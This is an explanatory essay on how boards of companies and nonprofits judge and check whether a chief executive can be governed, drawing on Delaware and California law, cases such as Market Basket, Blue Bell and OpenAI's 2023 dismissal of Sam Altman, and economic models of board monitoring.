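# How boards judge whether a chief executive can be governed, and how that judgement can be checked

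## What a board can do to a chief executive, and what it depends on the chief executive for

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company or nonprofit organisation. The chief executive is the employee who runs the organisation from day to day and answers to the board for the results. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, sets their pay and approves the organisation's largest decisions. Most directors of large organisations have other jobs, and many are independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no tie to management or a major investor that would bias their judgement. The chief executive often sits on the board and sometimes chairs it.

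Governability is a working term, not a legal one, for how far a board can in practice inform itself about its chief executive, direct and correct that person, and find a replacement if necessary. Replacing a chief executive is easy on paper, but boards have more trouble with information, because most of what directors know about the organisation comes from the person they are judging. Disputes between boards and chief executives are therefore often about candour, which means giving the board accurate and complete information, including what it needs but has not asked for.

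### The power to appoint and dismiss

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever they do business, so Delaware law governs their boards. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's management or direction, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which senior executives, or "officers", hold their posts. A majority of directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. Three directors can therefore dismiss a chief executive if only five members of a nine-member board attend. They do not need to prove misconduct, though the company may owe the chief executive money under an employment contract.

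Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board would therefore have to sign the consent to their own removal, so the board has to hold a meeting or act through a committee that already has its authority.

Nonprofit boards are in a similar position. Delaware has no separate nonprofit statute (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*), and a Delaware charity's board works under the same section 141 unless its certificate changes this. California has separate rules. Under *Corporations Code section 5213*, as Public.law prints it, a nonprofit's officers "serve at the pleasure of the board" unless the bylaws provide otherwise, and subject to any rights in an employment contract. A California board may delegate management to almost anyone if it keeps ultimate direction of the nonprofit, according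 to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*.

German directors have less freedom to dismiss a chief executive. A German stock corporation has two boards with no members in common, and the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board, as Daimler Truck says of its own structure. Appointments run for at most five years, and the supervisory board can end one early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty, inability to manage the company, or a shareholders' vote of no confidence. A dismissal stands unless a final court ruling overturns it. But German supervisors have firmer rights to information. Management must report to them on the state of the business at least quarterly, whereas Delaware's section 141 sets no such timetable. They can also demand a further report at any time, and a single member can demand one on behalf of the whole board.

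### Duties, and how little judges review

Directors hold their powers as fiduciaries, people who must use a power for someone else's benefit. Their duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and their duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation and keep their own interests out of it. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own explainer, describes a fairly low bar for care. Directors should read critically what management gives them, but judges intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. A company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

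Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they decide with due care and in good faith. The rule covers hiring and firing executives.

In 2008 Arthur Demoulas became chief executive of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain that now has ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. A court ruling described him as an excellent operator. He also told directors, "There's only one boss in the company," according to the ruling as quoted in Mondaq's *There's Only One Boss*. In August 2024 the independent directors gave him a list of their concerns about budgets, capital spending, access to managers and the choice of a successor. He resisted for months. In April 2025 the directors heard that his lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides,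 and at about the same time he approved a $15 million staff bonus without telling the board. The directors suspended him, commissioned an investigation led by a former acting US attorney, and later dismissed him.

Demoulas argued that the directors had removed him as chief executive in bad faith and at the bidding of his sisters, who held a majority of the votes, and that his results left no legitimate ground for removal. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the directors in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026) because he had not met his burden of proving bad faith or a lack of care. According to Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*, the court also accepted that directors may act on a credible risk without waiting for the harm to occur.

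The judge, J. Travis Laster, wrote that the directors "rationally concluded" that Demoulas's "longstanding resistance to board oversight", among other things, threatened the company. He added that one could say "reasonably or fairly", but the rule requires only rationality. In *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court's backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026), Andrew Liazos, one of Demoulas's lawyers, called the ruling disappointing and said the rule had severely limited what the court could review. A judge who upholds a dismissal under this rule finds that the decision was honest, informed and not irrational, but does not decide whether it was wise.

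David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a California jury in May 2026 that nonprofit directors owe fidelity to the organisation's mission as well as care and loyalty, because a nonprofit has no owners to serve. He said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important jobs, and that they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid expert for one side, at $1,500 an hour according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but this part of his evidence is close to the view of Aprill and colleagues, who write that directors' duties run to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes".

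A chief executive is harder to judge when the board's task is to see that a technology benefits humanity. A company's directors can at least look at earnings, but a board with this mission has no comparable figure and must rely more on what the chief executive tells it. Fewer people oversee such a board, too. It has no shareholders who could sue, so enforcement falls mainly to state officials. The California Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charities in that state, while Aprill and colleagues call Delaware "remarkably hands-off".

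### What directors do not see

Boards usually meet a handful of times a year. Between meetings, the chief executive's office typically drafts the agenda, assembles the papers for directors, and decides which managers will present. Someone has to do this work, and part-time directors could not run the organisation themselves. But a board that hears only good news cannot tell from that news alone whether the organisation is healthy or the chief executive is filtering out bad news.

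Demoulas was blunter than most. He refused to give directors his mobile number, said he did not use email or text, and kept nearly all contact to formal meetings. When one independent director made small talk with family members observing a meeting, Demoulas told him not to "fraternize with nonworking shareholders". A more tactful chief executive could restrict a board just as tightly and leave far less evidence for a court.

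The law mostly accepts that directors depend on officers for information. Delaware fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. California attaches conditions for nonprofit directors in Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5231*. They must believe the officer to be reliable and competent, must inquire further when circumstances call for it, and lose the protection if they learn something that makes the reliance unwarranted. A director who has caught the chief executive in one serious falsehood is therefore less likely to be protected when accepting the next statement unchecked, and may have to inquire further.

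Directors can be liable for failing to keep themselves informed. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this principle in the *Caremark* case of 1996, and the state's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors act in bad faith, and so breach their duty of loyalty, if they never set up a reporting system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. A charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect them, because the breach is one of loyalty.

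For a long time plaintiffs almost never got past the first stage. The best-known exception involved Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company that had to recall all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that killed three people. A shareholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go forward. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) took the facts from the shareholder's complaint, as a judge must at that stage, and much of the complaint rested on the board's own minutes. Over 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria. The directors met at least five times that year, and the minutes record no discussion of the tests. In April the directors heard of "a good report" from a state environmental regulator, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. So management told the directors about the favourable results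 and withheld the rest.

The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants, the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits, and management regularly briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this argument, writing that managers touch on some operational issue at every board meeting of every company, and that the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product, yet its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time on the agenda to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to the board.

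*Marchand* also bears on which directors are fit to judge a chief executive. One Blue Bell director had spent his whole career at the company and owed it to the chief executive's father. The lower court thought he was independent partly because he had voted against the chief executive on a proposal to split the roles of chair and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed, because suing someone is a much more serious step than outvoting them. Dismissing a chief executive is probably closer to suing them, so a director who has sometimes voted against a chief executive may still be unable to vote for removal.

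The case became the first *Caremark* claim to reach a full trial, which ended in March 2026. *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (Kay, 2026) reported a company vice president's trial testimony that the firm had found possible contamination in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products. This is one witness's testimony, not a finding by the court. Even after days of awkward evidence, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors as highly probable.

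Directors sued for failing to oversee a company seem to have good odds, because the duty only requires them to try. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew off an airliner in January 2024. The board had created an aerospace safety committee after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The committee received steady reports, which the plaintiffs' complaint described over ninety-five pages. Under the court's test, warnings count against directors only when the need to act is so clear that ignoring it "implies a conscious disregard of duty" (quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). The claims that survive tend to involve directors who had no oversight system at all or who did nothing about a plain warning. An early 2026 ruling on workplace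 sexual misconduct is of the second kind, and Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026) treats it as setting a precedent.

A board can therefore fully meet its oversight duty and still know only what the chief executive wants it to know. Directors who want to know more have to set up ways of getting information that do not go through the chief executive, and hardly anyone will require them to.

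### When someone else can dismiss the board

In many companies, a controlling holder has power over the board. This is a person or body with enough votes to choose the board whatever the other shareholders want. Holders of a majority of the voting shares in a Delaware company can normally remove any or all of the directors, with or without cause, but they cannot appoint a new chief executive directly. According to *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), a Delaware court refused to let a majority holder do that, because the directors are responsible for running the company. The holder must instead vote out the directors and elect others who will make the change.

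Whoever controls the shareholder votes can replace the directors fairly quickly, so a board's power over the chief executive depends largely on who that is. At Market Basket, the chief executive's sisters used their majority from 2019 to elect three outside directors over his objections, and those three eventually dismissed him. When the chief executive is the controlling shareholder, the directors can still legally dismiss him, but they can expect to lose their own seats soon afterwards. A staggered board slows the replacement of directors because they serve overlapping terms, usually of three years, and shareholders can remove them early only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise.

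A stockholder can control a company without holding a majority of the votes. The Delaware Code's rules on conflicted transactions count someone with at least a third of the voting power as a controlling stockholder if that stake and their managerial authority together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder who runs the company can fit that description.

Directors facing such a holder still owe their duties to the company, and judges sometimes enforce those duties. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery barred Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from a share restructuring that would have preserved its two co-founders' voting control. The board had used a special committee, a few directors without a conflict of interest who decide a matter for the whole board. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the court found a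 reasonable chance that shareholders could prove that the committee had acted to appease the founders. Although this was only a prediction about a trial, it shows how a committee can meet the formal requirements for independence and still, perhaps, be working for the person it is supposed to check.

A charity normally has no controlling shareholder. Its directors are often its only legal members, so they choose their own successors and nobody can outvote them. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit set up on this principle controlled a business in which employees and outsiders such as Microsoft had invested. Under rules OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in that business. On paper, this structure left the board unusually free to dismiss its chief executive.

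### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board and put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge for the interim. Their stated reason, in that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, an Axios article, cites a person familiar with the directors' thinking who said that no single incident led to the decision. A leaked company memo ruled out malfeasance and described a "breakdown in communications". Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft moved to hire both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whom the directors had also removed as board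 chair. Within five days the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board, alongside Larry Summers and the new chair, Bret Taylor.

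## What it means to say that a chief executive cannot be governed

OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that one of those directors, Helen Toner, told a court in 2026 that he had also resisted the board's oversight, while Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. Toner's two complaints are separate, because a chief executive can tell directors everything and still ignore their decisions, or follow every instruction while withholding information. The remedies also differ, so a board does better to split "ungovernable" into four questions and answer each on its own evidence.

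| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chief executive tell the board what it needs to know? | Directors hear bad news from the chief executive first, without asking, and other sources confirm it | Directors learn of a serious matter from the press, a regulator or an employee, and the chief executive already knew |
| Does the chief executive carry out the board's decisions? | The chief executive argues, loses the vote and does it anyway | The chief executive agrees in the meeting and nothing happens, or acts first and reports later |
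| Does the chief executive leave the board's membership and informants alone? | Managers talk to directors privately and keep their standing; a critical director serves a full term | The chief executive works to remove a critic, or hunts for whoever spoke to the board |
| Could the board in fact replace this person? | Directors can name someone to take over tomorrow and expect staff and shareholders to accept it | Nobody is ready, key people or customers would leave, or a shareholder would unseat the directors |

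The first three questions are about the chief executive's conduct. If the answer to any of them is still "no" after the board has plainly asked for a change, the board cannot govern this person. The question about replacement concerns the board's own position. Directors who could not replace their chief executive can govern only as long as he or she allows it.

### Reading the evidence

Even judges disagree about what a board needs to know. In 2015 John Haley, chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, was leading its merger with Willis. According to shareholders who later sued, a large Willis investor showed him a pay plan for the merged company worth more than $140 million over three years, against about $24 million under his existing plan. He did not tell his board, and then renegotiated the merger terms. The lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that a reasonable director would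 not have thought the pay proposal significant. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (Valihura, 2020), a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim proceed. A board should probably give most weight to omissions from which the chief executive stood to gain, since an honest person could make many of the others by misjudging what the board needed to know.

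A chief executive who carries out a decision in form only is harder to catch than one who refuses. Market Basket's directors asked Demoulas to bring them capital projects above $10 million before he committed the company. In November 2024 one of his deputies emailed them about a newly bought site in Maine, minutes before the company announced it publicly. Two months later Demoulas suggested that the finance chief could draw up a budget with one of the directors. The finance chief testified that he offered to start and Demoulas put him off. The Delaware Court of Chancery regarded this as passive-aggressive resistance, but it also found that the directors had presented their requests as proposals. Ignoring a proposal is weaker evidence than ignoring a recorded vote. In his favour, Demoulas had prepared cash-flow forecasts in 2021 and agreed with his sisters to pay shareholders $230 million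 over three years.

Changes in a board's membership prove little by themselves. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) reports that about a third of directors leave when a new chief executive arrives at a listed US company. A chief executive's dislike of a nominee also means little. Demoulas's opposition to the new directors mattered less than his control over whom they could hear from. He brought no other managers to board meetings. When a director asked him to bring the "head merchant", he replied that he was the head merchant. The corporate secretary, who drafted the minutes, was his personal lawyer. At one meeting he asked each director whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results, and her draft omitted the exchange although it was in her notes.

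Market Basket's board always had the formal power to replace Demoulas. An earlier board did so in 2014, citing his failure to give it information or to meet its members. A walkout and customer boycott followed, all the stores eventually closed, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The crisis ended when Demoulas and his sisters bought out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion and he returned as chief executive. He denied any part in the walkout, but the Delaware Court of Chancery found that he had led it. OpenAI's directors faced a similar obstacle in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive can also make replacement harder by neglecting to prepare for it. One of Demoulas's sisters testified that he told a board meeting "the best succession plan is no succession plan". He denied saying this, but the judge did not believe him.

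### Complaints that are about something else

A chief executive can run a business well and still be impossible to govern. In 2024 Steve Collins, an independent director of Market Basket, drew up a report card on its chief executive, Demoulas. He gave him an A for running the business, a B for payments to shareholders and a D for succession, communication and the treatment of the family. A chief executive who misses every target is still governable if they report each miss promptly and leave when asked.

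A single act of misconduct may justify dismissal without showing that the board had lost control. Directors learn more from how the chief executive responds. If the chief executive admits the misconduct and hands over the records, oversight has worked. If the chief executive destroys the records or retaliates against the person who reported the misconduct, the board has reason to doubt the chief executive's candour or the safety of its informants.

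Open disagreement is, if anything, a good sign, because directors learn the strongest case against their own plan. Demoulas was entitled to tell them that budgets were of little use. The problem was that he then offered to produce one and did not.

A chief executive's manner, whether forceful or mild, is a poor guide to whether he or she can be governed. During an argument over succession, Demoulas pounded the table so often that the people delivering lunch kept leaving the room. The judge listed his "imperious manner" among the things directors could rationally see as a threat, so a board may lawfully take manner into account. But a chief executive who pounds the table lets directors know his or her position. A conflict-averse one may be harder to govern, because he or she can tell each director what that director wants to hear. Directors who compare notes after separate conversations will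 find this out fairly quickly.

Sometimes the board is at fault. Demoulas testified that he could not think of anything he wanted to do that the directors of an earlier period had voted against. Such a board does not know whether its chief executive would accept a "no". A food company's chief executive should report listeria to the board without being asked, but it is less fair to blame someone for not volunteering a quarterly budget. *The Duty to Inform Bylaw* (O'Hare, 2019) argues for a bylaw that obliges officers to keep the board informed, which would remove some of the doubt about what they should report unasked.

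### Four hard cases

A chief executive with a controlling vote may be honest and still be impossible for the board to replace. The directors are then advisers in practice, and they should not let investors or the public think otherwise. They can still ask the chief executive to accept limits, such as a fixed number of independent board seats, but they should do so while relations are good because they will have no leverage later.

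A compliant chief executive who omits bad news is probably the most dangerous of the four, because the directors base every decision on an incomplete account and may never consider a replacement. This executive may also look like the best of the four. They carry out instructions and meetings are pleasant, so the directors have no reason to check.

A chief executive who defies the board openly and hides nothing is easier to deal with than the conflict makes it seem, because directors know what is happening and do not need a long inquiry before dismissing the chief executive. If directors have the power to replace this person and choose not to, the failure is theirs. Without that power, they cannot stop the chief executive's decisions, even though they know about them.

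Some chief executives can be governed only while results are good. Directors will struggle to identify them, because in good years there is little bad news to report and there are few unwelcome orders to obey. Years of smooth cooperation may therefore be weak evidence that a chief executive can be governed. Small failures, such as a late project or a lost customer, are more useful, and directors can ask whether they heard about each one, how soon and from whom. However, a board is least able to insist on answers during a run of good years.

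### Why success weakens a board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors can monitor a chief executive who helps to choose them. Their model starts with a period of results, from which the directors estimate the chief executive's ability. They can then dismiss the chief executive and draw a replacement from a pool, or negotiate with the incumbent over pay and over who fills empty board seats. Next they decide whether to pay for another signal of ability, which a more independent board is more likely to do. If the signal is bad enough, they dismiss the chief executive. The model ends with a final period of profits.

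An example with invented numbers shows what the closer look is worth. Suppose a replacement would bring profits of 100, and the incumbent is equally likely to bring 90 or 130. Keeping the incumbent without looking yields 110 on average. Directors who look first can keep an incumbent who would bring 130 and replace one who would bring 90, for an average of 115, so looking is worth 5. If the incumbent's record were so strong that the possibilities were 110 and 150, directors would keep the incumbent whatever they found, and looking would be worth nothing.

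The chief executive wants a board that monitors less, since new information can only raise the risk of losing the job. A strong record gives the chief executive bargaining power, because a replacement would probably do worse. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explain why directors give more ground on independence instead of simply paying more. Directors already consider themselves about as independent as they should be, and a small move away from the best point does them very little harm. If a move of size *d* lowers their payoff by *d*², then a move of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01, whereas a pay rise of 0.1 lowers it by the full 0.1.

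In this model, a board can lose the ability to govern a chief executive through concessions that each seemed sensible, without anyone lying or breaking a rule. The next chief executive then inherits the weaker board.

Graham and colleagues tested these predictions on listed US companies from 1918 to 2011, using more than 87,000 company-years of data. Board independence rose in the year a new chief executive took over, then fell with each further year in the job, and fell faster after strong results. Powerful chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs when results were poor. After new US rules in the early 2000s increased the number of independent directors, long-serving chief executives more often became board chair as well, so they may have regained some of the power they lost. The measure of independence is crude. It counts any director who never worked as an officer of the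 company and does not share the chief executive's surname, which would include an old friend or a supplier.

Other tests are less clear-cut. Adams and colleagues mention one study in which longer-serving chief executives had slightly more outside directors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a related model and found that most of the gain from bargaining went into the chief executive's pay, which fits poorly with the idea that directors mainly concede independence. A weaker board is also not always worse for the company. Adams and colleagues describe later models in which a chief executive puts in less effort if strong directors could take back the rewards by threatening dismissal.

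### Superstar chief executives

Some chief executives have this kind of power without any say over board seats. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue that it comes from a widespread belief that only this chief executive can produce exceptional returns. Directors who share the belief doubt their own judgement about strategy. They may drop a promising board candidate to avoid annoying the chief executive, and go easy on misconduct because losing the chief executive would hurt the company more. Since these directors may be fully independent and loyal to shareholders, appointing more independent directors might not help. Hamdani and Kastiel exclude chief executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, who held about 60% of Facebook's votes and didn't need star status to keep control.

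Their main evidence is how shareholders vote. Reed Hastings owned less than 2% of Netflix, and in 2013, 73% of the votes cast favoured a non-binding proposal to split his roles as chair and chief executive. Between 2013 and 2020, 25 governance proposals won majorities at Netflix, which disregarded them until its share price fell sharply in early 2022. At Oracle, a majority voted against Larry Ellison's pay six years in a row but re-elected him to the board at the same meetings.

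Hamdani and Kastiel think this power fades when investors lose faith in the chief executive, and that it is limited by how much the chief executive is worth to the company. If people credit a chief executive with 5% of a company's value, directors will tolerate misconduct that costs less than that and start to resist when it costs more. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, appeared in its advertisements and owned almost 30% of it. He lost his job as chief executive after public remarks that sent the shares down 11%, and gave up the chair the following year after further revelations.

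That limit works through shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders have much less reason to object when the harm falls on outsiders, so a board with a public mission cannot count on them to restrain a star. The limit may also take effect more slowly than Hamdani and Kastiel suggest. Graham and colleagues found that when powerful chief executives died or left through serious illness, the company's shares did about 3% better over five days than after similar departures of less powerful ones. Some chief executives apparently keep their jobs after investors have stopped believing in them.

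The idea of a star chief executive has reached the courts, but its legal standing is unsettled. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery listed many instances of Elon Musk's disregard for board oversight and used the idea in treating him as a controlling shareholder when Tesla set his pay, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). In December 2025 the state's Supreme Court restored the pay package without deciding whether he was a controlling shareholder, as Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* explains. Hamdani and Kastiel acknowledge that no clear test separates a star from someone who is merely good at the job, and that the belief in a star may be wrong. Directors who say that nobody else could run the company should therefore ask whether they have ever tested that belief.

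### When "ungovernable" means that someone lost an argument

Directors who fall out with a chief executive over policy have a motive to call that person ungovernable. Demoulas made a similar argument in court. In April 2024 the directors unanimously approved a raise and a bonus for him without mentioning any governance problem, and four months later they handed him their list. His sisters opposed his plan for one of his children to succeed him, and the list said that leadership would not pass to his children.

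That item was a dispute about policy, and a chief executive may take a side in one. Budgets, prior notice of large projects and access to managers are different, because directors need them whoever is right about the succession. A board answering the objection should rest its case on requests for these things. It should be able to show when it made the requests, that the chief executive understood them and had time to comply, and what he or she did instead. A useful check is to remove the disputed policy from the file and see whether a case remains. One did at Market Basket, where the Delaware Court of Chancery found that two of the directors had raised concerns about information for years, and that the requests were serious and not a pretext.

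The board must also show that it was not working for the other side. Market Basket's directors consulted the sisters, and one director told the sisters' children that who ran the company was "your decision". But when one sister pressed for faster action in 2023, the same director asked her to wait until he had met Demoulas again. The judge found that the directors were not beholden to the family. Because Demoulas had the burden of proof, the directors could win in court with weaker evidence than they would need to convince a sceptical employee or investor.

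The directors also gave Demoulas grounds to criticise them. In January 2025 he told them that the board would ultimately decide on his successor, and that it could look beyond his family if no relative was suitable. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that one director, Jay Hachigian, agreed that Demoulas had made the remark about looking beyond the family, but replaced it in the draft minutes with a line saying that Demoulas had shown no willingness to change his position. The judge said the edit was questionable but not evidence of bad faith. The edit would probably have damaged the directors' case if that case had rested on succession alone.

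## Getting information that does not pass through the chief executive

Most directors think their chief executive is candid with them. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 51% of the 167 respondents rated communication between the board and the chief executive excellent for candour, and another 40% rated it good. Executives seem a little less sure. Nearly a third of the 523 senior executives surveyed for PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) said management could be more open about key risks and challenges. The directors' satisfaction is weak evidence of candour, because their ratings cannot reflect omissions they never discovered.

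To discover omissions, a board needs other sources. Looking for them can backfire, though, if the chief executive responds by telling the board less.

### Why a stricter board may know less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a model of this problem. The same directors advise the chief executive and police them. The chief executive wants good advice, and directors who know more give better advice. But directors who know more are also more likely to overrule the chief executive, who dislikes this for its own sake and because staff and future employers may think less of an executive who has lost control. In their 2005 working paper, Adams and Ferreira set the model out in stages:

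1. Shareholders choose a board. The more independent the directors are, the less it costs them to oppose the chief executive.
2. The company has to pick a new project, and the chief executive learns which group of projects is worth examining. With probability *c*, directors know this only if the chief executive tells them. Otherwise they learn it too.
3. Directors have time to examine one group. If they know which is the right one, they discover the best project for shareholders. They also decide how hard to monitor, which sets the probability that they can impose their own choice.
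4. If the directors gain control, they choose the project. If not, they give advice and the chief executive chooses, with a bias away from what shareholders would want.

Informed directors monitor harder than uninformed ones because they know which project to impose and don't have to guess. A chief executive who shares information is therefore more likely to be overruled by the board, and the increase is larger if the directors are independent. The chief executive shares if *A* is at least *p* × *L*, where *A* is the value to the chief executive of better advice, *p* is the increase in the chance of losing control of the decision, and *L* is how much the chief executive loses if an informed board takes control.

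Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive who shares information with the board gets advice worth 6, and that losing control would mean a loss of 40. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 4, so the chief executive shares. With a strict board, it raises the chance by 25 points, an expected loss of 10, so the chief executive says nothing.

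The strict board then gets little use out of its independence. Suppose the chief executive's favourite project lies a twelfth of the full range away from the shareholders'. By Adams and Ferreira's formulas, a board that knows the facts takes control five times as often as an equally independent board that does not. Even an informed board with half the independence takes control two and a half times as often as a fully independent but uninformed board, which is guessing when it does so.

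Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, though not always. A chief executive who cares little about control will share information even with a fully independent board. One who cares a great deal about it may share information only with a board so friendly that shareholders would do better with a fully independent board that gets none.

Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be difficult to test how much information managers actually share. In their model, the chief executive can withhold information but cannot lie, and the disagreement with the board is over which project to choose. A chief executive who is hiding misconduct doesn't want advice about it and probably won't confide even in friendly directors. The model therefore gives boards a reason not to harass an honest chief executive, but it doesn't justify much trust in one whose honesty is in question.

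The model itself contains the best reply to it, which is to give directors sources that the chief executive does not control. These sources make *c* smaller, so directors learn more without being told. They also weaken the model's assumption that a board cannot punish silence because part-time directors do not know what they are missing. A board with other sources will sometimes find out what the chief executive knew and when, so silence becomes risky. Adams and Ferreira also suggest separating the board's checking and advising roles, as the German two-board system does and an audit committee partly does. A small committee can do the checking while the other directors give advice.

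### Time alone, and officers who answer to the board

The easiest step a board can take is to meet without management. The New York Stock Exchange requires the non-management directors of its listed companies to do this regularly. These sessions let directors pool what they already know, though they bring in no new facts from inside the organisation. A director who seemed to be alone in having doubts may find that others share them, or directors may discover that the chief executive gave each of them a different account of the same event.

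A chief executive can spoil these sessions by overfilling the main agenda so that only ten minutes are left, or by getting a full report afterwards from a friend on the board. When directors call a session specially, everyone also knows that something is wrong. Directors can easily avoid this by holding one at every meeting, even when there is nothing to discuss. They may still waste the time. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey of 701 directors, executives and governance professionals, the most common answer to what would improve their board's culture, at 34%, was challenging management more actively and constructively.

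Directors have to get new facts from people who work in the organisation, and a few officers hear most bad news before the board does. The general counsel, the organisation's chief lawyer, knows about legal threats and rushed approvals. The finance chief knows whether managers use the forecasts in the directors' papers. Internal auditors know which controls people ignore, and a safety lead knows which tests failed and which products went out before testing was finished. At Blue Bell, a quality manager with a fixed slot at board meetings could have told the directors about the listeria tests.

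For a direct reporting line to work, the officer should meet directors alone on a fixed schedule and be able to put items on the agenda. The board or a committee should also have to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. This approval probably matters most, since few people will keep bringing directors unwelcome news if the chief executive sets their bonus. Without regular meetings, an officer has to choose between staying silent and taking a drastic step, such as sending the memos about Altman that Sutskever sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023.

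Chief executives can get round these lines by appointing loyalists, understaffing internal audit, or asking to "tidy up" reports before directors read them. When one of these officers leaves, directors should ask to speak to them alone before their last day.

Meeting four officers for half an hour each, four times a year, takes only eight hours. The effect on trust is harder to judge. An officer with two bosses can take every lost argument to the board, and a chief executive who expects this may stop arguing openly with that officer. It helps if directors ask the officer whether the chief executive has already heard the complaint, and what the answer was.

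### Staff below the top team

Top executives depend on the chief executive for their jobs and have often made the important decisions with him or her. People one or two levels down may know more about a failing project and have less to defend. In Nasdaq's survey in late 2025, 62% of respondents said their board regularly met both top executives and the next level of managers. Another 20% said it met only top executives, down from 25% a year earlier. Few boards meet staff further down. According to the Society for Corporate Governance and Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly* (2024), 99% of 105 public companies offered new directors meetings with top executives, but only about 28% offered meetings with staff below the leadership.

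A board that hears only from the people it sees most often may get a flattering picture. In a PwC survey of executives, 71% of those who attended every board meeting rated their board excellent or good, against 17% of those who rarely dealt with it. They were rating the board, not the chief executive, and regular attenders may simply know more. Still, PwC advises directors to meet regularly with senior leaders other than the chief executive and finance chief, to check that confidence extends beyond the people closest to them.

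A chief executive can easily control what directors hear in meetings with managers by choosing who attends, rehearsing them, sitting in the room and questioning them afterwards. Directors can counter this by choosing whom they meet, visiting sites, and asking several people the same plain question before they have had time to agree on an answer. They should also tell the chief executive in advance that these conversations are routine. The main danger to trust is that a director starts giving instructions, which leaves a manager with two sets of orders, so directors should only ask questions.

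Some employees will not speak to a director under their own name. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed US company to give employees a way to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Other organisations can set up a similar channel by choice, as OpenAI did in 2024.

There is good evidence that employees know things that official watchdogs miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) identified who revealed each fraud reported between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 19% of the cases, more than any other group. Industry regulators revealed 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley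 and slightly more than half afterwards. The revised version, published in 2010, still concluded that detecting fraud depends on many different groups.

A board can't use this study to predict how well its own reporting line will work. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out those nobody caught and those a board dealt with quietly after an employee spoke up. Fraud is also much narrower than a lack of candour, since a chief executive can mislead directors for years without committing fraud. The 19% share is also modest, given that employees are at the company every day.

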